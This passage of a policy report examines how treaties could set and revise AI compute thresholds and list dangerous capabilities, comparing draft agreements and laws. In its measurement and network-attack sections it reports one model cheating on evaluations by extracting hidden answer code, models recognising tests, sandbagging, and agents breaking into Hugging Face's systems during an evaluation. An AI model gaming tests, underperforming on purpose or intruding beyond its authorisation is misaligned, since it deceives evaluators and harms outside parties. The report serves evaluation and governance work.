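| CITES Appendix III | One party | The party regulates the species and needs help | Until that party withdraws it | It needs no confirmation |
| International Health Regulations | WHO's Director-General, after expert advice | A serious risk of international spread | Three months, renewable | It lapses |
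| Anti-doping list | WADA | Two of three criteria | Until the next yearly list | It stands unless two-thirds of governments object |
| US temporary scheduling | The DEA | An imminent hazard to public safety | Two years, plus one | It lapses unless Congress extends it |

An expiry date on an emergency listing is useful only if the ordinary procedure can finish before it. The American three-year limit would have left enough time for the Novichok listing or mephedrone, but an emergency listing of chlorpyrifos made at the screening stage would have expired a few months before the conference decided. A shorter limit, such as the 30 days in one draft agreement on AI, makes sense only where the confirming body can meet within weeks.

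When the full procedure is slow, emergency listings could be renewed by a fresh vote, but the American case suggests that politicians will renew almost anything whose lapse would look dangerous. Making renewal depend on a published assessment by the expert body, with a fixed limit on the number of renewals, would help. However, a dangerous item could then escape control because the experts lacked money or time, as WHO's did. The party that asks for an emergency listing could reasonably pay for the review.

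## Putting AI training compute thresholds in a revisable annex

No treaty in force limits the computation used to train an AI model. When American and Chinese officials discussed AI in September and November 2026, they talked about dialogue and handling incidents, not limits on training. Researchers have drafted several agreements that include a numerical limit and a way to revise it, and the European Union and some American states have put similar numbers into law.

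A fixed limit on training compute gives less protection each year, because developers keep finding ways to build equally capable models with fewer calculations. The parties would have to lower the limit regularly to keep the same protection. By contrast, the Stockholm Convention's entry for chlorpyrifos will cover the same chemical in 2040 as it does now.

### Why the drafts count computation

Training compute is the total number of calculations used to adjust a model's internal settings, called parameters, during training. Developers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP). Several drafts set the limit at 10^24 FLOP, which is a trillion trillion operations.

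Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, and a developer can estimate how much a training run will use before starting it. The chips are also expensive and come from a few manufacturers, which makes them easier to track. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) say they would rather limit training by what the finished system can do, but nobody can confidently predict this beforehand. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt work towards AI far more capable than humans.

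Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed earlier proposals and also settled on compute. They followed Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who argued in 2024 that a compute threshold works as an "initial filter" to identify models that need a closer look. Among the alternatives, the number of parameters tends to rise with compute but is harder to monitor, and nobody has a standard measure of the quality of training data.

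Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, objected in the same year that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Her objection is stronger against a ban than against a filter, because a filter that catches a harmless model only makes the developer spend some time on tests and paperwork, while a ban stops the model from being trained. Most of the treaty drafts use compute for a ban, and most of the laws use it as a filter.

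A developer can also get round a limit on training. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing regime attaches an obligation to inference, the computation a model uses when it runs. A model that reasons for longer or tries a problem many times might match one trained with 100 times more compute. The survey also cites other ways to stay under a threshold, such as fine-tuning a smaller model or reusing parts of an existing one.

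According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a training threshold works only if training dangerous models requires large, monitored groups of chips and models below the threshold are not dangerous. Better methods for training across many small sites would undermine the first condition, and more efficient training undermines the second.

### The drafts compared

MIRI's draft agreement bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and bans using more than 10^23 FLOP to further train an existing model. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in advance. These limits are in the text of the agreement, but Scher and colleagues call the figures guesses and expect that negotiators might move such details elsewhere.

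The website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has another version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. It sets the same thresholds but has a quite different procedure for changing them. The table compares these two versions with two other drafts and with the EU's law.

| Text | Ban above | Oversight above | Who changes the figures | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
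| MIRI agreement (2025) | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for further training of existing models | 10^22 FLOP | A technical body, subject to an American or Chinese veto | The technical body can grant them, subject to the same veto |
| Web version | Same | Same | A secretariat, with a majority of a 15-member council | Two-thirds of the council |
| Miotti's treaty (2023) | 10^24 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP | An agency that the parties have yet to create; the parties review the figures yearly | None for particular uses |
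| Conditional AI safety treaty (2025) | No fixed ban | Figure left open | AI safety institutes | None, even for an international research institute |
| EU AI Act (2024) | None | 10^25 FLOP | The European Commission, unless the Parliament or the Council objects | Developers can contest the classification |

In the MIRI agreement, the United States and China are the only initial members of the Executive Council, and each can veto the technical body's decisions. The two governments can add members, but each new member would also get a veto. An ordinary threshold change seems to stand unless a member vetoes it, and the draft sets no deadline for a veto. If delay would create a security risk, the Director-General can change a threshold at once, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it by consensus.

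The emergency clause does not limit emergency changes to lowering a threshold, so a Director-General who feared that an outside state was catching up could raise one. It also does not specify whether the Director-General may reissue a change after it lapses, so a Director-General could keep a rejected limit in force a month at a time.

The web version gives five council seats to the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten to elected states. If the members can't reach consensus on a change within 24 hours, a majority of those present and voting decides, and no member has a veto. A quorum is two-thirds of the members, so with ten present and all voting, six states could change a threshold for the whole world, even if the United States and China both voted against it.

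Under Article IV of the web version, the council needs a two-thirds vote to exempt activities such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, but only a simple majority to change the threshold for everyone. If all 15 members vote, a medical exemption needs ten votes and a general increase needs eight. Supporters of an exemption who fell short could get what they wanted by raising the threshold for everyone. The council could fix this by requiring a two-thirds vote for any increase. Neither version requires exemptions to expire, although the record of methyl bromide suggests that they should.

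The web version is much stricter about changes to its main text. Under Article XIV, an amendment that the council recommends passes unless any party rejects it within 90 days. The 90-day rule seems to come from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the web version leaves out the vote that follows an objection under that convention.

Under the draft treaty in Miotti (2023), *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, the parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds. Miotti recognises that dangerous systems will need less compute over time, but the draft's articles on revision contain no voting rule. An international agency would eventually adjust the thresholds, but the parties promise only to negotiate its creation in good faith. Until the agency exists, parties that disagree about a threshold would also have to settle how to decide it.

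The conditional treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues would have AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models in countries such as Britain and Japan, revise the compute threshold. This resembles the early drug conventions, under which medical experts decided what to control. The institutes could act quickly and could add measures besides compute. But they belong to governments, and the proposal does not explain what happens if the American and Chinese institutes reach different figures.

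The annex would also need rules for counting compute. Miotti defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers, while the MIRI agreement counts the higher of the 16-bit equivalent and the operations actually performed. Developers often train with shorter numbers to save time, so the same training run could fall under the limit in one treaty and over it in the other. Scholefield and colleagues note that researchers also disagree about whether to count computation after the main training run. The parties could weaken a threshold considerably by changing these definitions without changing the number.

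### Thresholds already in law

Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce serious risks, but can argue against the classification. The threshold is in an article, but the Commission can change it by delegated act, a kind of secondary law. A delegated act takes effect if neither the European Parliament nor the Council of the EU objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. This procedure is similar to the silence procedure of the Chemical Weapons Convention, but faster.

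*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) offers the EU procedure as a model for a treaty, because regulators must be able to revise thresholds quickly. It proposes adjusting the threshold based on tests of models' abilities. The Commission can revise its threshold without asking member states to ratify anything, but it already has authority over a single market. An international secretariat would have no such authority unless governments ceded it.

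In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order, which is no longer in force, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations and let the Secretary of Commerce revise the figure. A 2024 California bill with the same initial threshold would have let a state agency change it, but the governor vetoed the bill. The state's 2025 law on frontier models also uses 10^26. Officials may recommend a new definition each year, but only the legislature can adopt it. New York's RAISE Act uses 10^26 as well.

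These laws show that politicians will accept a compute threshold that triggers reports and safety plans. They are weaker evidence that politicians would accept a threshold that triggers a ban, since no government has prohibited a training run for being too large.

### How quickly a threshold ages

Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability has historically fallen 3-fold a year. They rely on a 2024 study of language models by Anson Ho and colleagues, who estimated that the requirement halves about every eight months. The study's range of five to 14 months is equivalent to a fall of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. A rate of 6-fold a year is slightly above that range and therefore useful as a pessimistic case.

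The Novichok listing took 600 days, or about 1.64 years. If the compute needed for a given capability fell 3-fold a year, it would fall about 6-fold in that time (3 to the power 1.64). If it fell 6-fold a year, it would fall about 19-fold. The table applies the same calculation to other procedures.

| Time to change the list | Example | Fall at 3-fold a year | Fall at 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
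| 30 days | Limit on emergency changes in the MIRI agreement | 1.1-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 7 months | Two nitazene opioids | 1.9-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 1 year | Uncontested change under the Chemical Weapons Convention | 3-fold | 6-fold |
| 600 days | Novichok agents | 6-fold | 19-fold |
| 3 years | Usual gap between CITES meetings | 27-fold | 216-fold |
| 52 months | Chlorpyrifos | 117-fold | About 2,400-fold |

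If governments wanted to stop models that take 10^24 FLOP to train today, and took 600 days to act, the limit would need to be about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP on the day it entered into force, at the slower rate of progress. They could allow for this by setting the new limit for the date it takes effect, but they would have to agree on a forecast of progress.

Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer (the design behind current language models), cut the compute requirement 7.2-fold on its own. A 30-day emergency power is most useful for a jump of that size. In an ordinary month, a threshold loses only about a tenth of its value, so a yearly revision would be enough.

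The parties also cannot lower the threshold indefinitely, because small training runs are hard to find. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips could reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in two years. By the same arithmetic, 100 chips would reach 10^24 in about four months. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) write in *How to Catch a GPU* that 100 such chips fit into a 12-metre container without unusual cooling equipment that could reveal them. They think that satellites can reliably detect facilities of about 10,000 chips or more, unless the owner hides them.

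Satellites alone cannot enforce the 10^24 limit even now. The MIRI agreement relies on governments to find existing chips, move any group of more than 16 into monitored sites and track new ones from the factory. If the parties lowered the limit 3-fold every year, it would reach 10^22 in a little over four years, or in about two and a half years at 6-fold. Somebody could then break the ban in a week with the 16 chips that the agreement leaves unmonitored.

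Scher and colleagues' most controversial clause bans research that makes AI training more efficient, partly because they expect that without the ban, ordinary consumer computers would eventually be enough to train the models the treaty is meant to restrict. The ban would be hard to enforce, since much of the work needs only a few skilled people. But if a treaty permits such research, its compute threshold will work for only a few years.

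### Pressure to raise the number

Regulators also face pressure to raise thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the compute used for the largest models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, frontier training runs grow from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP in about 20 months, and a threshold that once covered a handful of the largest models soon covers many ordinary ones. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by the middle of 2025.

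The developers of those models would all like a higher threshold, and some have a good case. The same 2026 study records a recommendation that the EU raise its threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically. Raising the threshold makes sense if the purpose is to supervise only the leading companies, but it works against the purpose of catching models above a certain level of danger.

Suppose that a law sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP and that efficiency improves 3-fold a year. Two years later, a developer can match the original 10^25 model with about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. If regulators then raise the threshold to 10^26, a developer could escape supervision with a model just under it that is about as capable as one that would have needed 9 × 10^26 FLOP at the start, 90 times the original threshold. Regulators could defend the increase only if society had learned to cope with such models in the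 meantime, or if the first threshold had been far too cautious.

The treaty therefore has to state the purpose of its compute threshold. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as systems no more than a year behind the best on general tests. That definition covers newer systems as the industry advances and keeps the group of supervised developers small. It doesn't take danger into account, so the best systems would be supervised even if they were harmless, while a dangerous system two years behind the leaders would not be.

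Proposals for bans differ widely on the number. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which specify a prohibited level of training compute. The limits span a thousandfold range, from 10^24 to 10^27. Miotti's own proposed treaty of 2023 put the ban at 10^24, while *A Narrow Path*, a later plan he wrote with three co-authors, puts it at 10^27. The later plan also limits the speed of computing facilities, so the two are not directly comparable, but the change shows that even people who want a ban can greatly revise their proposed limit within two years.

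Liu Chong, of the Chinese research institute CICIR, argues that no single threshold can permanently separate safe from unsafe systems. The ageing calculation supports him, at least for compute. This is a strong argument against writing a number into the main text of a treaty, where changing it might take decades, but a weaker one against putting it in an annex, which is meant to let the parties change it. It is also a reason to combine compute with tests of what models can do.

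### Testing the decision rules on a threshold

When a revision procedure stalls, the existing rule stays in force, which for most treaties is neutral, or at least predictable. But a fixed compute threshold becomes more permissive over time, so a government that blocks a revision gets looser controls without having to win a vote for them.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's silence procedure, under which a change takes effect unless a state objects, would work well for routine changes that follow a published estimate of training efficiency. But any state with a large AI company could object and force a vote at the next conference. Efficiency is improving 3-fold a year, so the compute needed to reach a given capability would fall by half during a delay as long as the one after Russia's Novichok objection. The procedure would need a conference that can meet within weeks.

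Scher and colleagues argue that requiring consensus makes their proposed agreement resistant to short-term pressure to relax the limits. But consensus lets either government block lowering a limit as well as raising it, and an unchanged limit becomes looser as training becomes more efficient. Parties to the Rotterdam Convention, who also needed consensus, failed to list chrysotile at ten meetings, although two governments may find it easier to agree than 167.

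A practical reason to give the United States and China a veto is that, under any treaty on compute, a chip-making power that was outvoted could make chips outside the treaty's controls. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss an agreement that relies on chips with built-in controls, and expect governments to renegotiate its thresholds continuously, both up and down. They point out that nothing would stop a country that makes its own chips from producing them without the controls.

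A two-thirds vote would prevent one government from freezing the threshold. If 150 parties voted, 100 could lower it over the opposition of every country with a leading AI company. Most of those 100 would give up little, because no one in them trains such models. They might also vote to raise it if they thought the controls kept useful AI from them. A double majority like the Montreal Protocol's would suit a threshold better, requiring a majority of the states with large stocks of AI chips and a majority of the rest. The states with chips could still block a change together, but none could block one alone.

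The right to object kept whaling countries in their convention, but it let them keep killing some whales. A similar right would do much more harm in an AI treaty. If the United States kept the old compute limit while China accepted a lower one, Chinese companies would fall behind, and China would have little reason to comply for long. A dangerous model trained above the new limit in an objecting state could also affect every other party. A partial solution is the South Pacific fisheries rule, which requires an objecting state to adopt a measure of equivalent effect. Under such a rule, a state might keep its old compute limit if it accepted stricter inspections, but a review panel would have trouble deciding whether the inspections were equivalent to the lower limit.

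The parties could agree in advance on a formula that lowers the threshold by a fixed proportion each year unless they vote to stop it. A government that wanted looser controls would then have to win a vote, and deadlock would no longer erode the protection. None of the drafts compared here includes such a formula, and neither does the EU AI Act.

The rate is hard to choose. At the low end of Ho and colleagues' range, a limit of 10^24 should fall to about 9 × 10^22 after four years. At the high end, it should fall to about 1.3 × 10^21, roughly 70 times lower. A formula that lowers the limit too slowly weakens the ban, while one that lowers it too fast stops research that poses no danger and may lead the parties to abandon the whole agreement. If a ban on efficiency research succeeded, any historical rate would be too fast.

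A better version would have the expert body measure progress every year and publish a new threshold, which would take effect unless a large majority rejected it, much like the yearly anti-doping list. The technical body in the MIRI agreement would supply some of the evidence, because it could test models trained with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP and see how their abilities change. Governments may be unwilling to give experts that much control over an industry they consider vital, but they would probably accept it more easily for a threshold that triggers inspections than for a ban.

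### Raising the limit and ending the agreement

A formula that only lowers the compute threshold would eventually need a way to raise it, because most supporters of a ban want the ban to end once AI is safe. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that raising a compute limit far enough amounts to ending the agreement. He surveyed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, naval forces, climate and the ozone layer, and found none that spelled out the conditions for ending the treaty entirely.

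Finke recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation works out when development could safely resume. This gives governments certainty, but companies could use the period to prepare for a burst of training on the day it ends. He would also let a state withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, because builders have completed a frontier data centre in about that time. A state that feared a newcomer outside the agreement could then leave before it lost its lead. The MIRI agreement requires 12 months' notice, and the departing state must give up or disable its large groups of AI chips. That protects the remaining parties better, but a government that expects to need an exit may refuse to join.

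If a simple majority can raise the threshold as well as lower it, as in the web version, eight states could in effect end the treaty by changing its annex. That power goes beyond the technical matters governments usually leave to an annex. Like the Montreal Protocol, an AI agreement could reserve its quick procedure for tightening limits. Raising the threshold would then require a larger majority that includes the states with the most chips, and a published assessment of why the larger models were safe.

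## Criteria and evidence for listing AI capabilities

A compute threshold regulates AI models by the amount of computation used to train them. Governments could instead list dangerous capabilities, such as attacking computer networks unaided. Each entry would set a capability threshold, the level of demonstrated ability at which the treaty's controls apply. Such a list would address the harm more directly and could cover a dangerous model trained with little compute. But nobody can test a model before it exists, and test results are much less certain than a count of training operations.

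The parties would have to decide whether an ability belongs on the list, and someone would then have to decide whether each new model has it. Most of the difficulty for AI is in the second decision, which is usually easy for chemicals because a laboratory can identify a substance such as chlorpyrifos in a sample.

### Existing candidates for a list

In September 2025 more than 200 public figures, including ten Nobel laureates and a former head of the OPCW, asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, according to Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). Their statement, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, lists engineered pandemics and large-scale manipulation among the risks but does not specify any red lines. Its organisers want to prohibit certain uses and behaviours, whereas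 a treaty entry listing a capability would apply to a model whatever its owner intended. A treaty could do both, like the Chemical Weapons Convention, which combines a ban based on purpose with schedules of chemicals subject to inspection.

Poe Zhao, who analyses Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that the most practical starting points for the US-China dialogue were incident notification, uncontrollable AI agents and misuse by non-state actors. He added that China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 names models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or break out of test environments, but that the framework is only guidance.

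The European Union already has a revisable annex of sorts. The Commission can use the criteria in Annex XIII of the AI Act to designate a model as posing systemic risk, and can update those criteria by delegated act, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. The criteria include a model's size, training data, compute, benchmark results, autonomy and number of users. They help officials judge a model as a whole, but they don't show developers which abilities are dangerous.

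The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary code drafted by independent experts, is more specific. Developers who sign it must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattack and harmful manipulation. The code also lists 14 capabilities that may be sources of risk, but some, such as using tools and processing images or sound, are so common that a treaty listing all 14 would cover nearly every commercial model. The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU) and the International AI Safety Report 2026, prepared by a panel of scientists led by Yoshua Bengio, identify much the same four areas of risk.

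Developers have written the most detailed thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five criteria that a capability must meet for the company to track it. There must be a plausible route to harm, tests must be able to measure the capability, and the harm must be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. These criteria resemble the Stockholm screening test, except that the company's own leaders apply them.

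OpenAI sets two levels, High and Critical, for each capability it tracks. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing danger and requires safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level could create a new kind of danger and requires safeguards during development as well.

| Source | Chemical and biological weapons | Cyberattack | Loss of control | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
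| Global Call (2025) | Engineered pandemics | Not named in the statement | Named | Named |
| International AI Safety Report (2026) | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| EU code of practice (2025) | Named, with nuclear and radiological weapons | Named | Named | Named |
| OpenAI's framework (2025) | High and Critical levels | High and Critical levels | High and Critical levels, for self-improvement | Dropped in 2025 |

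The lists agree fairly well on subjects but much less on the level at which an ability becomes dangerous. A model reaches OpenAI's High level for biology if it can give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. Anthropic's similar threshold, CB-1, is for significant help to people with basic technical training. The companies differ more at the next level. Anthropic's CB-2 concerns novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes. OpenAI's Critical level also covers a model that, if connected to laboratory equipment, can make an already regulated agent without human help, and such a model might stay below CB-2.

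The EU code and OpenAI's framework also define cyber risk differently. The code's criterion is whether a model significantly lowers the barriers for attackers or increases the impact they can achieve, while OpenAI's is whether a model can attack "hardened" (well-defended) targets. A model that helps amateurs break into badly protected small businesses might meet the first criterion but not the second.

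### Why a capability is harder to list than a chemical

A molecule is the same in every laboratory, but an AI model's capabilities depend on its tools, instructions and computing time. In September 2026, ARC Prize scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, its benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle-like games, using its standard set-up. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI-designed features for managing what the model keeps in view. ARC Prize uses the lower score to compare Astra with other models. A regulator worried about misuse would want the higher score, because an attacker will use the best tools available. The EU code takes this approach by requiring testers to match the skill of the attackers they have in mind.

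Successive versions of a model can also differ widely. On a capture-the-flag hacking exercise, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). A treaty that named individual models would be out of date within months, so an entry would have to describe an ability, much as a class-based entry describes a family of chemicals.

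Measurement is harder still when the model cheats. In June 2026 METR (2026), an American organisation that tests AI models, tried to estimate the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured in a skilled human's working time, that a model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR obtained three results from the same data:

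- If cheating counts as failure, the estimate is about 11.3 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 40.
- If METR discards those attempts, it is 71 hours, with a range of 13 to 11,400.
- If cheating counts as success, it is over 270 hours.

METR considers none of these figures robust. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, so whether a model met a treaty threshold of, say, 100 hours would depend on the scoring rule. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often a model cheats. Either scoring rule can be defended. A model that breaks out of a test has not shown that it can do the task, but it has shown some skill at breaking out, which matters if the listed ability is hacking.

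Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. METR observed that Sol reasoned a good deal about the evaluation environment, and the International AI Safety Report found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. OpenAI calls deliberate or systematic underperformance "sandbagging", and its framework proposes either using testing methods that overcome it or making a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability. OpenAI also treats any test result as a lower bound, since users may later find better ways to draw out a model's abilities. Success on a test is therefore much stronger evidence for a regulator than failure, whereas a chemist can often show that a substance breaks down quickly.

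Developers hold most of the evidence about AI capabilities, whereas under the Stockholm Convention any government with a laboratory can measure a chemical in its own rivers. METR had access to Sol's unedited reasoning and to a version without the usual safeguards only because OpenAI provided them. Its conclusion that Sol was not far more capable than other leading models was based partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions, but warns that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information.

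### A worked test: autonomous network attack

The following test, modelled on the Stockholm Convention's review, illustrates how experts might assess a capability in four steps: identity, measured level, likely harm and need for global action. The test does not appear in any treaty or draft agreement.

**Identity.** A possible entry would be "the ability of an AI system to take control of a defended company network, given only a goal and widely available tools, without human help". Here, "system" covers the model together with its tools. "Without human help" also needs a definition, as OpenAI's handling of Astra shows. Under OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), one way to reach the Critical level is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems "without human intervention". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the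 model had reached this level, explaining that it could find and exploit such flaws across many well-protected systems without a person "guiding each step". The second wording is looser because it allows a person to step in occasionally. OpenAI may only have been simplifying, but two governments could reach opposite findings if they read a treaty entry in these two ways.

**Measured level.** The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network in which an attacker must complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control. With a budget of 10 million tokens (the fragments of text a model processes), the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for OpenAI's GPT-4o in August 2024 to 9.8 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, so an annex entry would also have to specify the budget.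 In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts.

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a system's success rate. If three succeed, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The pass mark therefore matters a great deal. If a system's true rate is 30%, a rule that requires at least one success in ten would list it 97% of the time, while a rule that requires at least five would list it only 15% of the time.

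The one-success rule suits this capability better, because an attacker can try many networks and needs to break into only a few. It would also include some weaker systems. A system with a true success rate of 5% would meet the threshold in about 40% of such tests. More attempts would reduce both kinds of error but take more computing time.

**Likely harm.** AISI's simulated network had no active defenders and did not penalise a model for setting off alarms. Completing it shows that a system can take over a weakly defended network, but not how it would perform against a bank. There is also evidence from outside the laboratory. During a cyber evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI said in August that Astra had not been involved.

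The main counter-argument is that defenders can use the same systems to find and fix flaws first, as OpenAI hopes. Large companies probably can, but a small hospital may take months to install a fix. Harm to weakly defended organisations is therefore likely. It is much less certain that the harm would be severe by OpenAI's definition, because neither the simulation nor the Hugging Face intrusion came close to thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. The result of this step depends on whether the treaty requires "significant" harm, as Stockholm does, or something worse.

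Showing a need for global action is the easiest step. An attacker in one country can reach a network in any other, and a government that restricts its own developers gains little if foreign ones release equally capable systems. Some developers publish their models' parameters for anyone to download, and Zhao points out that once people have copies, the developer has little ability to control or withdraw them.

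Autonomous network attack would probably pass all four steps, though the case for likely harm is the weakest. Security firms have good reasons to attack networks with their owners' consent, so instead of a ban, the entry could require safety tests, protection against theft and restricted access, with an exemption for authorised testing. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI released Astra two days after designating it Critical, with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions.

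### Biological help for novices

The evidence on biological weapons is much thinner. Only one randomised trial has measured whether AI helps novices with practical laboratory work. The research group Active Site ran it from June to August 2025 with 153 participants, who tried tasks that stand in for some of the steps in making a virus. About half could use AI models of the time, while the rest had only the internet. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

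This trial is weak evidence that AI does not help. With so few participants succeeding in either group, a trial of its size would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, and the pooled estimate was a 1.4-fold improvement, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The models tested are also more than a year old, and no one has published a similar trial with models from 2026.

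The Stockholm wording on precaution would allow such a proposal to proceed, though a sceptic could fairly say that this trial does not show that significant harm is likely. But that objection is only about whether mid-2025 models had the ability. Hardly anyone disputes that a model with the ability would be dangerous.

As a precaution, the parties could list the ability to give significant help with biological weapons before any model is known to have it. This is fairly easy to justify because the entry restricts nobody if no model has the ability, although developers would have to pay for tests. Mistakenly listing a chemical does more damage because it takes an existing product off the market.

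Applying the entry to a particular model on precaution alone is harder to justify. Developers already do this voluntarily. According to the International AI Safety Report, several companies added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make such weapons. OpenAI treats all three models in the GPT-5.6 family as High in biological and chemical risk (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). These companies accept the burden of their own caution, but a treaty body would impose it on others, including researchers who want help with vaccines.

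### How much proof an entry should need

Four standards of proof are available for deciding whether a model has a listed ability. The grouping and the assessments in the table are illustrative and do not come from any existing treaty.

| Standard | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect indicator | Training compute or a general benchmark score above a set level | May have little to do with the listed ability |
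| Not ruled out | Testers cannot show that the model lacks the ability | Catches harmless models when tests are poor |
| Demonstrated | Independent testers reproduce the ability | Misses models that hide it or that testers handle badly |
| Actual harm | Someone has used the ability to cause damage | Comes too late |

The EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold is an indirect indicator, and *Article 51* allows the European Commission to supplement it with benchmarks and other indicators. Under *Recital 111*, thresholds and benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and risk. This requirement is sensible, but METR's three estimates for Sol suggest that some of the best available measurements would not easily meet it.

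OpenAI used the second and third standards in turn. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, and continued testing. On 1 September, after gathering more evidence, it designated the model Critical.

A treaty could copy this sequence. A finding of "not ruled out" would bring temporary controls that expire unless independent testers confirm the ability within, say, 90 days. But testers may still be unable to rule out the ability when the period ends. If the controls lapsed anyway, developers would benefit from making their models hard to test, while extending the controls could keep a harmless model restricted because the tests are bad. A better rule would let the controls lapse only if the developer had given the testers full access, so that developers would not gain by withholding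 it.

Better testing alone would not show whether the entry addresses the right danger. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that governments could confirm that a model scores below a set figure and still need a separate analysis to know whether the rule serves its purpose. The likely-harm step is meant to supply that analysis, so the parties should repeat it whenever they change the test.

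### Who would review the evidence

Developers know their models best and can test them earliest. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff advises on whether a model has crossed a threshold, and the company's leadership decides. This is quick, but a treaty could not rely on it alone, because the company loses money if it decides that a threshold has been crossed.

Government institutes such as AISI have the skills and some of the access needed to test models, but few countries have one. Other governments would have to rely on their results, and China and the United States would be unlikely to accept each other's findings against their own companies. An international committee like the Stockholm Convention's would have more legitimacy than the institutes but less expertise. It could review results from at least two institutes in different countries, and developers could submit evidence and speak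 but not vote.

Any of these reviewers would need access to the models. The EU code requires developers to use qualified outside evaluators for most new models that pose systemic risk, and suggests at least 20 working days for most tests. A developer may go without them if it searches early and finds no qualified evaluators. When evaluators study models already on the market, a developer's disclosure rules may not normally delay publication by more than 30 working days. A treaty could apply that limit to all reviewers, a rule that would have removed METR's main reservation about its work on Sol.

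Zhao describes a further proposal by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, to place an independent evaluator inside each company with continuing access to training. The evaluator could see an ability develop instead of testing for it at the end, when the model's release date is already fixed. Zhao notes that Chinese rules let regulators inspect training data and algorithms but give no outside evaluator such a role. Governments may also fear that a foreign evaluator would pass on trade secrets.

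Baker and colleagues expect that states could eventually confirm test results without exposing models or code, by using security features in AI chips and monitoring devices attached to the chips. Much of this equipment does not exist yet or is untested against determined cheating. Until it is built and tested, staff interviews and whistleblower protections are more realistic safeguards.

Publishing a test lets outsiders check the result, but developers could train their models to pass or fail it, and detailed biological tasks could instruct the people the treaty is meant to stop. OpenAI says that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. The committee could publish the ability being tested, the pass mark and the results, and keep the tasks secret.

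### Removing an entry

Defences improve, so an ability that is dangerous in 2026 may matter much less in 2030. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion when it revised its Preparedness Framework in 2025, on the grounds that the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm and called for responses from society as a whole. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that a need for wider measures does not relieve the company of its own responsibility. OpenAI could make the change without persuading anyone outside the company, whereas removing a capability from a treaty's list would need at least a published review and a vote.

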